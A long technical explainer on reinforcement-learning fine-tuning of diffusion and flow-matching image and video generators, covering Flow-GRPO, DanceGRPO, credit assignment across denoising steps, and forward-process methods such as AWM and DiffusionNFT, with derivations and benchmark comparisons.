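Each competing method had an offline version, which took all its images from the pretrained model, and an online version. Every 40 updates, the online version replaced the model that generated its images. Liu and colleagues compared the methods using two rewards, PickScore and GenEval's automatic checks of objects, numbers and positions. They show the results only in graphs. Flow-GRPO performed best by a wide margin on both rewards, and online DPO came second. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved during training, but RWR did not.

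RWR's failure here is odd, because training on the best image of each group is the same as RWR with an extremely large β, and that did work. The β used was probably too small. GenEval's rewards lie between 0 and 1, except that images with more than twice the requested number of objects can score below zero. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best image in a group would count at most 2.7 times as much as the worst, and the model would mostly learn to imitate its average output. Liu and colleagues describe a search over settings only for online DPO, where they varied the strength of the tie to the pretrained model (λ in the notation used here, although DPO papers call it β). They found that training could collapse when the tie was too weak. Based on the formula above, this may be because with a small k the loss flattens out only after the network has moved a long way. A similar search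 might have improved RWR.

The other online methods also trained on older images than a policy gradient normally would, and they used fewer of the images they had scored. Out of every 24 images, supervised fine-tuning learned from one and DPO from two. Online DPO still came second. Like RWR and supervised fine-tuning, it uses an approximate likelihood instead of the probability of a denoising step, but it did better than both, and unlike them it moves the model away from bad images. This suggests that some of the policy gradient's advantage over RWR comes from learning what to avoid. Several more recent methods take this into account and return to the denoising loss.

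## How does the method work on flow-matching models, and how is credit divided among steps?

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are flow-matching models. Like diffusion models, they turn noise into an image over many steps, but their usual sampler adds no noise after the start. A policy gradient needs random steps with known probabilities, so DDPO can't train these models unless the sampler changes. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., May 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., May 2025) solve this in nearly the same way. Both make the sampler random during training and then apply GRPO, which compares the images in a group generated for the same prompt.

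### A straight path between image and noise

Flow matching mixes a training image x_0 with Gaussian noise z along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · z.

Here t is a fraction instead of a step number. At t = 0 the result is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t increases, x_t moves along the line at a constant velocity, z − x_0. The network learns to predict this velocity from the noisy image, the time and the prompt:

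L(θ) = E [ ‖(z − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² ].

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted velocity in steps of size h:

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · v_θ(x_t, t, c).

Lines from many images pass close to any given x_t, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their velocities. This average changes along the way, which bends the sampler's path. Following a single straight line would take only one step, but following the bent path takes many short ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses 40 by default.

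The velocity also gives estimates of both ends of the line, the clean image x̂_0 = x_t − t · v_θ and the noise ẑ = x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ. A flow-matching model therefore predicts the noise as an older diffusion model does, but in a different form, so Xue and colleagues could use one training method for both.

### Making the sampler random

Adding noise at every step, with no other change, would leave the images too noisy. Suppose each image is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the same distribution as the noise. Halfway along the path, x_t has a variance of 0.5 and the best velocity prediction is zero, so a deterministic step leaves the variance at 0.5. Adding noise with a variance of 0.049 would raise it to 0.549. To prevent this, the sampler can shrink x_t by 4.9% before adding the noise. Shrinking lowers the variance to 0.452, and the noise raises it to 0.501.

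Liu and colleagues derive the general form of this correction:

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · [ v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) · ẑ ] + σ_t · √h · ε,

where ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise and σ_t controls how much of it the sampler adds. The term with ẑ removes some of the noise the network believes is already there, and the last term replaces it.

The correction cancels the effect of the added noise on the probability density p_t. Random movement carries more samples out of crowded regions than into them. Over a short step, this changes p_t in the same way as pushing every sample in the direction −∇log p_t at a speed of σ_t² / 2, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the image. The correction is therefore an equal push in the opposite direction. For a known clean image, x_t is Gaussian with mean (1 − t) · x_0 and standard deviation t, so the gradient of its log density is −z / t. Averaging over all the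 clean images that could have led to x_t gives ∇log p_t = −ẑ / t, and substituting this into the correction gives the formula above.

The random and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution of noisy images at every t, although individual trajectories differ. The match is exact only for a perfect network and infinitely small steps. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* prints the random sampler without the correction, and that version wouldn't preserve the distribution.

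Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution:

p_θ(x_(t−h) | x_t, c) = N( x_t − h · [ v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) · ẑ ], σ_t² · h · I ).

This has the same form as a denoising step in DDPO, so the formulas for log-probabilities, importance ratios and clipping carry over. Liu and colleagues use the noise schedule

σ_t = a · √(t / (1 − t)),

with a = 0.7. At t = 0.5 the square root is 1, so σ_t = 0.7. At t = 0.9 it is 2.1, and at t = 0.1 it is 0.23. With ten equal steps, the noise added at these three times has a standard deviation of 0.22, 0.66 and 0.07 respectively. (The formula is infinite at t = 1, so a program has to use a finite value for the first step.)

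After training, users can go back to the deterministic sampler, because both samplers use the same network. Liu and colleagues mention a speech project that instead had the network predict a variance along with the velocity, but this requires retraining the pretrained model before reinforcement learning.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with LoRA on 24 A800 GPUs, using groups of 24 images at 512 by 512 pixels. Their main task used GenEval's automatic checks as the reward. For counting prompts, the reward is 1 minus the relative counting error, so an image with two giraffes instead of four earns 0.5. For colour and position prompts, an image earns part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also correct.

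They gave more training prompts to the skills the original model lacked. For every seven prompts about position, there were five about counting, three about giving each object its own colour, and none about single objects. They also removed training prompts that matched a test prompt with the objects in a different order. The model improved most where it had been weakest:

| GenEval category | Before training | After training |
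|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| A different colour for each object | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 0.84 overall. Liu and colleagues' model scored higher, but they had trained it on the same type of prompts and with the same automatic judge as the test, so its higher score doesn't mean that it follows prompts better in general.

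Tests on objects and counts left out of training give a better idea of what the model learned. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 classes of objects and tested it on 20 others, where the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. They also trained on prompts asking for two, three or four objects and tested on five or six, where accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The model clearly learned something about counting that carried over to larger numbers, but it still got those numbers wrong more than half the time.

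On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and the score for object counts rose from 0.593 to 0.675. The score for texture, which the reward didn't cover, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724.

For the second task, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with certain words on it. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, though this result may not apply fully to posters or book covers because all the prompts describe signs. A third model, trained on PickScore, increased its score from 21.72 to 23.31. All these runs included a KL penalty, which mattered a good deal for image quality and variety.

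### How much noise, and how many steps

On the text task, Liu and colleagues varied the noise level a. At a = 0.1, the images in a group differed too little, and the reward improved slowly. Training became faster as a rose to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 didn't help further. At much higher levels, the noise ruined the images, every reward was zero, and training failed.

In runs without a KL penalty, generating the training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster on all three tasks, with the same final reward. Cutting the number to 5 didn't reliably speed up training further and sometimes slowed it down.

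The 10-step training images look worse, with shifted colours and blurred details. But GRPO uses only the differences in reward between images in a group, and a defect that all 24 images share affects their rewards about equally. The finished model still generates images in 40 deterministic steps, so its users never see these defects.

Part of the problem comes from the random sampler, because its correction is exact only for very small steps. In a simple calculation with equal steps, a = 0.7 and a perfect noise estimate, the noise left in the finished image has a standard deviation of about 0.02 with 40 steps, 0.08 with 10 and 0.17 with 5, compared with 1 for pure noise. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that random and deterministic sampling gave images that looked the same at 40 steps.

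Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, replace the sampler with one that keeps the total amount of noise right even for large steps:

x_(t−h) = (1 − t + h) · x̂_0 + √((t − h)² − s²) · ẑ + s · ε.

Here s is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. The estimated noise and the fresh noise together have a variance of (t − h)², which is exactly what the straight path requires at that time. At the last step t − h is zero, and s is zero too, so no noise remains. Savani and colleagues got visibly cleaner training images this way, and the reward rose faster. (Their printed version of Flow-GRPO's sampler has the wrong sign in the correction term, which exaggerates its excess noise, but the calculation above uses the right sign and still finds some.)

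### DanceGRPO

Xue and colleagues use the same kind of random sampler but train differently. They start all images for one prompt from the same noise, because they found that different starting noises made video training unstable and led the model to exploit the reward. Sharing the starting noise also makes the comparison between images fairer, because they then differ only through the noise drawn during denoising, and a policy gradient can reinforce those draws. They also train on only some of the denoising steps and omit the KL penalty, which made little difference in their experiments.

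DanceGRPO trains on more than 10,000 prompts and argues that DDPO becomes unstable beyond small sets, giving fewer than 100 prompts as an example. However, Black and colleagues had trained DDPO on 398 prompts, though these were only names of animals. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, which both methods can train, DDPO raised the HPS version 2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.297, and DanceGRPO raised it to 0.365. With the CLIP score as the reward, DDPO raised that score from 0.363 to 0.381, and DanceGRPO raised it to 0.421.

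The results on FLUX depended on the choice of reward:

| Model | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPS v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on human preference alone made the model worse at drawing the right objects in the right places. Adding the CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, made the preference gain smaller, but all three scores were still higher than the original model's.

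DanceGRPO was also an early demonstration of the method on video. Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on 64 H800 GPUs with the VideoAlign reward model. The visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. They describe the motion gain as a 181% improvement, but a percentage means little if the score's zero point is arbitrary, as is usual for reward models trained on comparisons. VideoAlign was also used for both training and evaluation.

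### Random steps in a moving window

When every step is random, training on all of them takes a lot of computation, and the sampler can't use the faster solvers designed for deterministic sampling. DanceGRPO reduces the computation by training on a random selection of the steps, but *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that a small selection gives much worse results. *Neighbor GRPO* avoids both problems by keeping the sampler deterministic. *MixGRPO* instead adds noise only during a short window of consecutive steps and keeps the sampler deterministic before and after it. Only the steps in the window have probabilities to differentiate, so the program trains on those alone.

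The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves towards the clean image during training. The model first learns which layouts earn high rewards and then works on details. Moving the window in this order worked better than placing it at random. Even a window that stayed at the earliest steps gave competitive results, so those steps probably account for much of the benefit.

On FLUX, MixGRPO raised ImageReward from 1.088 to 1.629 in nearly half the training time of DanceGRPO, which reached 1.436. MixGRPO also uses a cleaner random sampler, similar to that of Savani and colleagues, so some of the improvement may come from better training images rather than the window.

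The program must still generate each full image to compute its reward. MixGRPO-Flash, a faster version, takes fewer, more accurate deterministic steps after the window and cuts training time by 71% compared with DanceGRPO. Li and colleagues don't speed up the steps before the window, because the noise inside it would magnify the faster solver's errors and spoil the images.

### One reward for every step

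Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give every trained step of a trajectory the same advantage, as DDPO does. But the steps do different jobs. Savani and colleagues explain this by splitting an image into patterns of different fineness. Broad patterns, which change slowly across the picture, are much stronger in natural images than fine ones, while noise is equally strong at every scale. For a pattern of fineness k, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

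((1 − t) / t)² / k^α,

where α is a positive number that describes how quickly the strength of natural images falls off. Take α = 2, a typical value. If a broad pattern becomes as strong as the noise at t = 0.9, a pattern ten times finer reaches that point only at about t = 0.47. The early steps therefore fix the layout, and the late steps fill in the details.

A single reward doesn't separate these contributions. Suppose an early step gives a car the wrong colour and later steps correct it. If the finished picture scores well, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

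Such errors cancel over many samples, as in the earlier two-step example. But they make each gradient estimate noisier, and a better division of credit could reduce that noise.

Flow-GRPO's equal advantages also don't give the steps equal influence. With its noise schedule, the contribution of one step to the gradient works out as

−A · (1 + a²/2) · (√h / σ_t) · ε · ∇v_θ.

With equal step sizes, 1 / σ_t is the only factor outside the network that changes from step to step. σ_t falls from 2.1 at t = 0.9 to 0.23 at t = 0.1, so the later step counts about nine times as much if the network's predictions are equally sensitive to its parameters at both steps. Savani and colleagues found that early steps change the expected reward most, so the default weighting favours the steps that change it least.

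### Estimating the reward along the way

One solution is to measure how much each step improves the image. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, take every noisy image x_t in a trajectory and finish it with the deterministic sampler. The reward of the result, R_t, estimates what the final reward would be from that point. A step's own reward is the change it causes,

R_(after the step) − R_(before the step).

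If a step takes the estimate from 0.6 to 0.7, it receives 0.1, even if later steps spoil the picture.

The earlier two-step example shows why this helps. Its trajectory went from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.15, and the reward was the final value. Without further noise, the trajectory would have ended at 0.1 from 0.4 and at 0.25 from 0.5. The first step therefore raised the reward by 0.15, and the second lowered it by 0.10. The first step's noise was positive and the second's was negative, so both steps now push θ in the right direction. When both steps were credited with the final reward, the second pushed θ the wrong way. The gradient estimate still averages 1.5, but its variance falls from 5.25 to 2.5, so about half as many trajectories give the same precision. If a reward depended equally and linearly on the noise of ten steps, the variance would fall tenfold.

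This works perfectly in the example because finishing without noise gives exactly the average outcome. For images it is only an approximation, and errors in the estimated rewards can push the model in a wrong direction that more samples won't correct. Deng and colleagues tried finishing each image in a single step, which means scoring the estimated clean image x̂_0. This did worse than ordinary Flow-GRPO. At an early step, x̂_0 is a blurred average of many possible pictures, and reward models were mostly trained on sharp ones. Two steps worked better, and using all the remaining steps worked best. Compute rose from 11 GPU hours per 20 training updates to 13 and then 19, but the most accurate version still reached a higher reward in the same training time.

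Using Flow-GRPO's model and main settings, Deng and colleagues obtained these results:

| Training reward | Original model | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 |

The first two scores had little room left to improve. With DenseGRPO, PickScore rose almost twice as far above the original model's score as with Flow-GRPO. On DeQA, a model that rates distortions and other visual defects, DenseGRPO scored lower than Flow-GRPO on all three tasks, for instance 4.06 against 4.22 after training on PickScore. Better credit assignment raised the chosen score faster but did not improve the technical quality of the images.

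The estimated rewards also revealed a problem with the noise schedule. At a = 0.7, nearly every trajectory lost reward in the second-to-last step, presumably because too little time remained to remove the added noise. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise separately for each step. They raise it while about as many trajectories gain reward as lose it, and lower it otherwise. Training with the estimated rewards already beat Flow-GRPO under the old schedule, and the new schedule improved it further.

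Savani and colleagues developed nearly the same method, but they finish each noisy image in five steps and scale the advantages differently. Deng and colleagues normalise the gains separately at each step, so a tiny improvement in a late step counts as much as a large one in an early step. Savani and colleagues normalise over all steps together, so large early gains keep their greater weight. In their comparison, normalising over all steps together led to faster learning, but both versions ended with similar rewards.

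They trained on PickScore and tested on a different measure, GenEval. With classifier-free guidance, their model scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68. Without guidance, both scored 0.60. The main advantage is speed. Training reached the same reward 20 to 40% sooner overall, even though generating and finishing the images took roughly twice as long per update.

In a longer run on GenEval itself, their model reached 0.87 after 400 GPU hours. They compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO after the same time, a figure from the original paper. Flow-GRPO's finished model reached 0.95, so the comparison is about how quickly the methods learn and doesn't show that the new method reaches a higher final score.

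### Branching from a shared beginning

Another way to find out what a step contributed is to repeat it with different noise. The program denoises one image part of the way, then splits the trajectory into several branches, each with its own noise. The branches share a history, so differences in their final rewards must come from what happened after the split. If one branch leads to pictures with an average reward of 0.8 and another to an average of 0.6, the step that began the first branch deserves credit.

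Branching also saves work because the program computes each shared beginning only once. Sixteen separate images with ten steps each require 160 denoising steps. If one trajectory splits in two after step 2, and every branch splits again after steps 4, 6 and 8, the result is also sixteen images but requires only 62 steps. But images from a late split are very similar, so sixteen of them provide less information than sixteen independent ones.

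*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times faster this way with about the same final quality, and that BranchGRPO improves alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO while cutting training time by 55%. These figures may not match the original papers. For DenseGRPO, the survey gives a GenEval score of 0.74 and a PickScore of 23.1, whereas Deng and colleagues report 0.97 and 24.64.

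*BranchGRPO* (2025) reports that the results depend on where trajectories split and which branches the program drops to save time. Both choices can substantially affect how stable the reward is during training. The method combines the rewards of later branches into a reward for the step they came from, but how best to weight them is still an open question.

A related method, G²RPO, adds noise at a single randomly chosen step and makes all the others deterministic, so the differences between the final images come from that step alone. MixGRPO similarly limits noise to a window of steps, although it was designed mainly to save time.

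### Changing the weight of each step

The simplest approach keeps the single final reward and changes how much each step counts. TempFlow-GRPO, which also uses branching, multiplies the advantage by a number proportional to σ_t · √h, the standard deviation of the noise added at that step. The σ_t in this weight cancels the 1 / σ_t in the gradient formula above, so early and late steps of equal size count equally. This is a good reason for the weighting, which Savani and colleagues call hand-designed. The weighting requires no extra image generation, but it doesn't distinguish good early steps from bad ones.

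PCPO also reweights the steps. According to the survey, it makes each step's credit proportional to the size of its policy gradient, with strong gains over methods such as DanceGRPO, especially for long trajectories. Choosing the weights requires judging which steps matter, whereas methods that use estimated rewards or branching measure how much each step matters but need more computation.

Credit can also go wrong between prompts. In a group of poor images for a hard prompt, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares each image's reward with the model's recent average over all prompts. On its own, this could favour prompts that tend to score high, as with the small whale pictures in the earlier file-size example. AdaGRPO reduces this risk by choosing prompts on which the model currently scores close to its average.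 In the paper's tests, training only on the easiest prompts made the model much worse, and training only on the hardest was barely better than training on a random selection. AdaGRPO can be added to Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO, but it does not address how to divide credit among steps.

### From research to released models

Much of this research comes from companies that build image and video generators. Several of Flow-GRPO's developers work at Kuaishou, and DanceGRPO comes largely from ByteDance. Most of the MixGRPO team works at Tencent, and Deng and colleagues include researchers from Alibaba. Li and colleagues also tested MixGRPO on two Tencent models, HunyuanImage-3.0 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, and reported consistent gains.

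These experiments show that the methods work on large, current models and that developers have the code and hardware to use them. The results don't show how developers trained the released versions of those models, because in each case the researchers further trained an existing model, and a company can publish a method without using it in its products. Evidence of actual use would have to come from a developer's technical report that lists reinforcement learning among the training stages and names the method and the rewards.

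## Are the likelihoods of single denoising steps needed at all?

Black and colleagues attributed DDPO's advantage over reward-weighted regression (RWR) to its exact step likelihoods. Since September 2025, however, several groups have returned to the denoising loss and trained faster than Flow-GRPO, which uses step probabilities as DDPO does. Their methods are called forward-process methods because they add noise to finished images, as ordinary diffusion training does.

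### The denoising loss inside the policy gradient

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, argue that DDPO was a kind of denoising training all along, but with noisier targets than it needed. (This is a different Xue from the lead author of DanceGRPO.)

The first part of the argument is algebra. When a flow-matching model uses a random sampler, the mean of each step is a fixed combination of the current image x_t and the predicted velocity v_θ. The log-probability of the step depends on the squared distance between this mean and the image that the sampler drew, x_(t−h). One can therefore write it as

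log p_θ(x_(t−h) | x_t, c) = −k_t · ‖v_θ − v_step‖² + constant,

where k_t is a positive number and v_step is the velocity that would have put the mean exactly on x_(t−h). Making a step more probable is the same as training the network to predict v_step. Ordinary training would use the target z − x_0 instead, which depends on the finished image x_0 and the noise z mixed into it.

The second part compares the two targets. Suppose the images along a trajectory have the same joint distribution as if someone had taken the finished image and gradually added noise to it. Then v_step equals the ordinary target plus independent noise that averages to zero. Multiplying both by the advantage doesn't change this, because the advantage depends only on the finished image. The two targets therefore give the same gradient on average, but v_step varies more. For a step from t to s = t − h, the extra variance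 in each number of the latent image is

s² / (t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²).

At t = 0.5 this comes to 3.2 with ten equal steps and 18 with forty. The ordinary target has a variance of only 2 if the numbers in the latent image have a variance of 1. Shorter steps make each target worse because the fresh noise hides the small movement towards the image. But they also provide more targets to average, so the noise in a whole trajectory's gradient grows much less than these figures suggest.

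Xue, Ge and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64 ImageNet, once with clean targets and once with noisy ones. The models with noisy targets still improved but took considerably longer to reach the same FID. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 15, the variance of the target was 597 with clean images and about 891,000 with noisy ones. The models learned to imitate real images, without a reward, so the results support the claim about variance but don't show how much the higher variance slows reinforcement learning.

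Real training only roughly meets the argument's conditions. The steps have to be very short, and the network's velocity has to be correct for the images it currently generates. The sampler also has to add as much noise as the theory of reversed diffusion requires, which corresponds to a = √2 in Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. Flow-GRPO uses a = 0.7, about half as much, so its trajectories wouldn't meet the conditions even with tiny steps. The two gradients also agree only at the current parameters, before the first update from a batch.

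### Advantage weighted matching

If the noisy targets bring only extra variance, one can simply use the clean ones. Advantage weighted matching (AWM) generates a group of 24 images for each prompt, computes their advantages and throws away the intermediate images. It then adds fresh noise to every finished image at several noise levels, six in the main experiments, and minimises the average of

A · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (z − x_0)‖² + λ · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c)‖².

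The first term lowers the ordinary training error for images with a positive advantage A. It raises the error for images with a negative advantage, which makes the model less likely to produce such images. The second term keeps the network close to a reference model, which in the main experiments was a moving average of the network's recent parameters.

AWM looks a lot like RWR, since both multiply the denoising loss by a weight that depends on the reward. But AWM's weights can be negative, and it generated new images after every update, whereas Black and colleagues' version of RWR did so only every 400 updates.

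Training doesn't use the trajectory, so any sampler can generate the images, including deterministic ones, which don't provide the step probabilities DDPO needs. In Xue, Ge and colleagues' tests, deterministic and random samplers led to very similar rewards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, AWM reached a GenEval score of 0.985, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO.

### DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains on finished images. NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning. The method first converts each reward into a number g between 0 and 1. To do this, it subtracts the group's average reward, divides by a scale factor, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and rescales it so that an image with the average reward gets 0.5.

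We can read g as the probability that an image is good. We could then use these probabilities to sort the images at random into a good set and a bad set, and train a separate model on each. The model that generated the images, v_old, produces a mixture of the two sets, so at any noisy image its predicted velocity lies on the straight line between those of the good model and the bad model. The direction from v_old towards the good model is therefore also the direction away from the bad one, and DiffusionNFT changes the network in this direction. This resembles classifier-free guidance, with the predictions of the good and bad models in place of predictions with and without the prompt.

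The program never trains the two models separately. It defines both in terms of the one network it is training:

v⁺ = v_old + η · (v_θ − v_old)

v⁻ = v_old − η · (v_θ − v_old).

The loss is then

L = g · ‖v⁺ − (z − x_0)‖² + (1 − g) · ‖v⁻ − (z − x_0)‖²,

where η controls the size of the change, with smaller values producing larger changes. (The paper calls it β.) With unlimited data and a perfect network, the minimum lies at v_old plus 2/η times the improvement direction.

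It helps to look at a single sample. The loss is smallest when

v_θ = v_old + ((2g − 1) / η) · ((z − x_0) − v_old).

Suppose the velocity is a single number, the old model predicts 2, the ordinary target is 3, and η = 1. For the best possible image (g = 1), the network should predict 3, as in ordinary training. For an average image, it should predict 2, as the old model does. For the worst image (g = 0), it should predict 1, which is the same distance from the old prediction as the target, but in the opposite direction.

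This solves the problem that led Fan and colleagues to set negative weights to zero in their supervised training. In AWM, if a negative advantage outweighs the penalty, the loss for that sample keeps falling as the error grows, and only the other samples limit the error. DiffusionNFT gives every sample, even a bad one, a finite target. Like DDPO and unlike RWR, it also leaves the model unchanged when all the images in a group earn the same reward.

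When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that handles bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. They conclude that negative examples are essential for diffusion models. That may be too general, since fine-tuning on only the best image of each group improved the model in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Zheng and colleagues started from a model without guidance, which produces much worse images, and training a model on its own bad images may harm it more than training it on decent ones.

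They also varied how quickly v_old follows the trained network. Replacing it completely after every iteration gave fast progress at first and then a collapse, while changing it very slowly made training stable but impractically slow. Because v_old both generates the images and appears in the loss as the point from which the network moves, these results don't clearly show that on-policy data caused the collapse. AWM uses separate models for these two purposes, and on-policy images gave it a slightly better final score than images from a moving average of the model.

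### How much faster are these methods?

The headline speedups over Flow-GRPO, 25 times for DiffusionNFT and 34 times for AWM, are each the top of a range. On four tasks, DiffusionNFT was between 3 and 25 times as fast in elapsed time. Neither paper names the GPUs used in its comparison.

DiffusionNFT's best-known result is a rise in GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO started from 0.63 and needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Both started from the same pretrained model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scores 0.63 with classifier-free guidance and 0.24 without it. Some of DiffusionNFT's improvement therefore replaces what guidance would have supplied without any training. Reaching this quality without guidance is still useful, because each sampling step then needs one network prediction instead of two.

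A fairer comparison appears in the paper's appendix, where both methods start from the model without guidance:

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 iterations | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Text accuracy | 0.96 after 1,000 iterations | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 iterations | 24.03 after 2,000 |

DiffusionNFT needed between about a seventh and half as many iterations. Its final scores were only slightly higher on the first two tasks, so its advantage there is mostly speed.

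For AWM, Xue, Ge and colleagues report GPU hours under two configurations. The earlier one used what they describe as Flow-GRPO's own sampling settings. The later one used a more accurate sampler with 14 steps and no guidance, and also changed the weights on the noise levels and the reference model. These are the speed-ups over Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO's sampling settings | Later settings |
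|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 8.0 times | 16.5 times |
| Text accuracy | 23.6 times | 19.1 times |
| PickScore | 10.5 times | 34.7 times |

The 34.7-fold speedup comes from using 27.6 GPU hours instead of 956. It falls to about 10-fold with Flow-GRPO's sampling settings, so the new loss accounts for only part of the gain. The speedup on the text task changed in the opposite direction, partly because the later run had to reach an accuracy of 0.92 instead of 0.89. On FLUX, a larger model, AWM was 8.5 times as fast for text and 6.8 times as fast for PickScore.

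### Changing one thing at a time

AWM and DiffusionNFT each change several parts of the training at once. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tried to find out which part matters, again with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They varied three choices:

- The objective, meaning how the advantage and the likelihood enter the loss. They compared GRPO with three simpler alternatives.
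- The likelihood estimate. One version adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps, as DDPO does. The other computes the evidence lower bound from the finished image, using the denoising loss.
- The sampler that generates the training images, either random or deterministic. Step probabilities require a random one, so this choice is free only with the lower bound.

The simplest objective is close to plain REINFORCE. It has no clipping and doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, and images are generated without guidance. Choi, Zhu and colleagues report that removing clipping made a negligible difference to final performance.

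They conclude that the likelihood estimate matters most. With every objective they tried, training was faster and reached better scores with the lower bound than with step probabilities. Their best combination raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, which took about 11 hours on eight H100s. By their measurements, this was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. The starting score again comes from sampling without guidance.

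These two ratios imply that DiffusionNFT was about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in this comparison, below the range that Zheng and colleagues report. Such speed-ups evidently depend a good deal on how well each team tunes the methods it compares and on the score at which it ends the measurement.

On GenEval, using the lower bound substantially reduced the training time needed to reach a score of 0.95, and generating the training images with a deterministic sampler reduced it further. The second reduction is also partly due to the lower bound, which makes deterministic sampling possible.

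In the AWM experiments, by contrast, the two kinds of sampler performed about equally well, possibly because AWM's random sampler was more accurate than the basic one in Flow-GRPO. If so, results may depend on the quality of the training images rather than on whether the sampler adds noise.

### Weighted velocity matching

Zheng and colleagues describe DiffusionNFT as free of likelihoods, while AWM's derivation begins with an approximate likelihood. In practice the two are nearly the same. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, show that both fit the form

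W · ‖v_θ − (z − x_0)‖² + λ · ‖v_θ − v_anchor‖².

The first term is the ordinary training loss with a weight W that depends on the reward and can be negative. The second keeps the network near an anchor, which is another model's prediction for the same noisy image. Multiplying out the squares in DiffusionNFT's loss gives these two terms, apart from a constant factor and terms that don't involve v_θ. Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), a 2026 method derived from control theory, makes the same updates as a loss of this form. RWR is the special case with positive weights and no anchor.

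| Method | Weight W | Anchor | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | always positive, larger for higher rewards | none | 0 |
| AWM | the advantage | a reference model | constant |
| RAM | the reward | the pretrained model | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 2g − 1 | a moving average of the model | η − (2g − 1) |

In the last row, W and λ always add up to η, so DiffusionNFT's loss has a minimum for every sample. When the weight is negative, the anchor becomes strong enough to compensate.

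The lead author of this paper also led the design-space study, which had called likelihood estimation the key to the whole problem. Here he and his colleagues argue that likelihoods are the wrong starting point for diffusion models. When a model trains on images it has just generated, the two views lead to the same method, because maximising the lower bound with signed advantages is the same as weighted velocity matching. They differ for images from an older model, where the likelihood view requires an importance ratio. Choi, Guo and colleagues say that estimating this ratio from denoising errors gives biased and very noisy values, and their method leaves it out.

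They tested the method on generating images from text, videos from text, and videos from a starting image. On Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, it achieved the highest overall score of the methods compared on VBench, a video benchmark, at a much lower estimated training cost than the methods that use step probabilities. It matched or slightly beat DiffusionNFT and RAM, as one would expect from such similar methods. Rewards for visual quality tended to favour nearly motionless videos, so they added a reward for motion.

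### Models that need only a few steps

Generating new images usually takes up most of the training time. Few-step models reduce this time by producing an image in one to four steps, but many of them predict the average velocity u over an interval from t down to s, so that a single step can cross it. The losses above all require the velocity at one moment, which an ordinary flow-matching model predicts.

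One can recover it from

v = u + (t − s) · du/dt,

where du/dt is how fast the average changes as t moves along the trajectory. The same rule applies to a car. If its average speed over the past two hours is 40 kilometres per hour and that average is rising by 10 per hour, the car is now travelling at 40 + 2 · 10 = 60. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to models of this kind.

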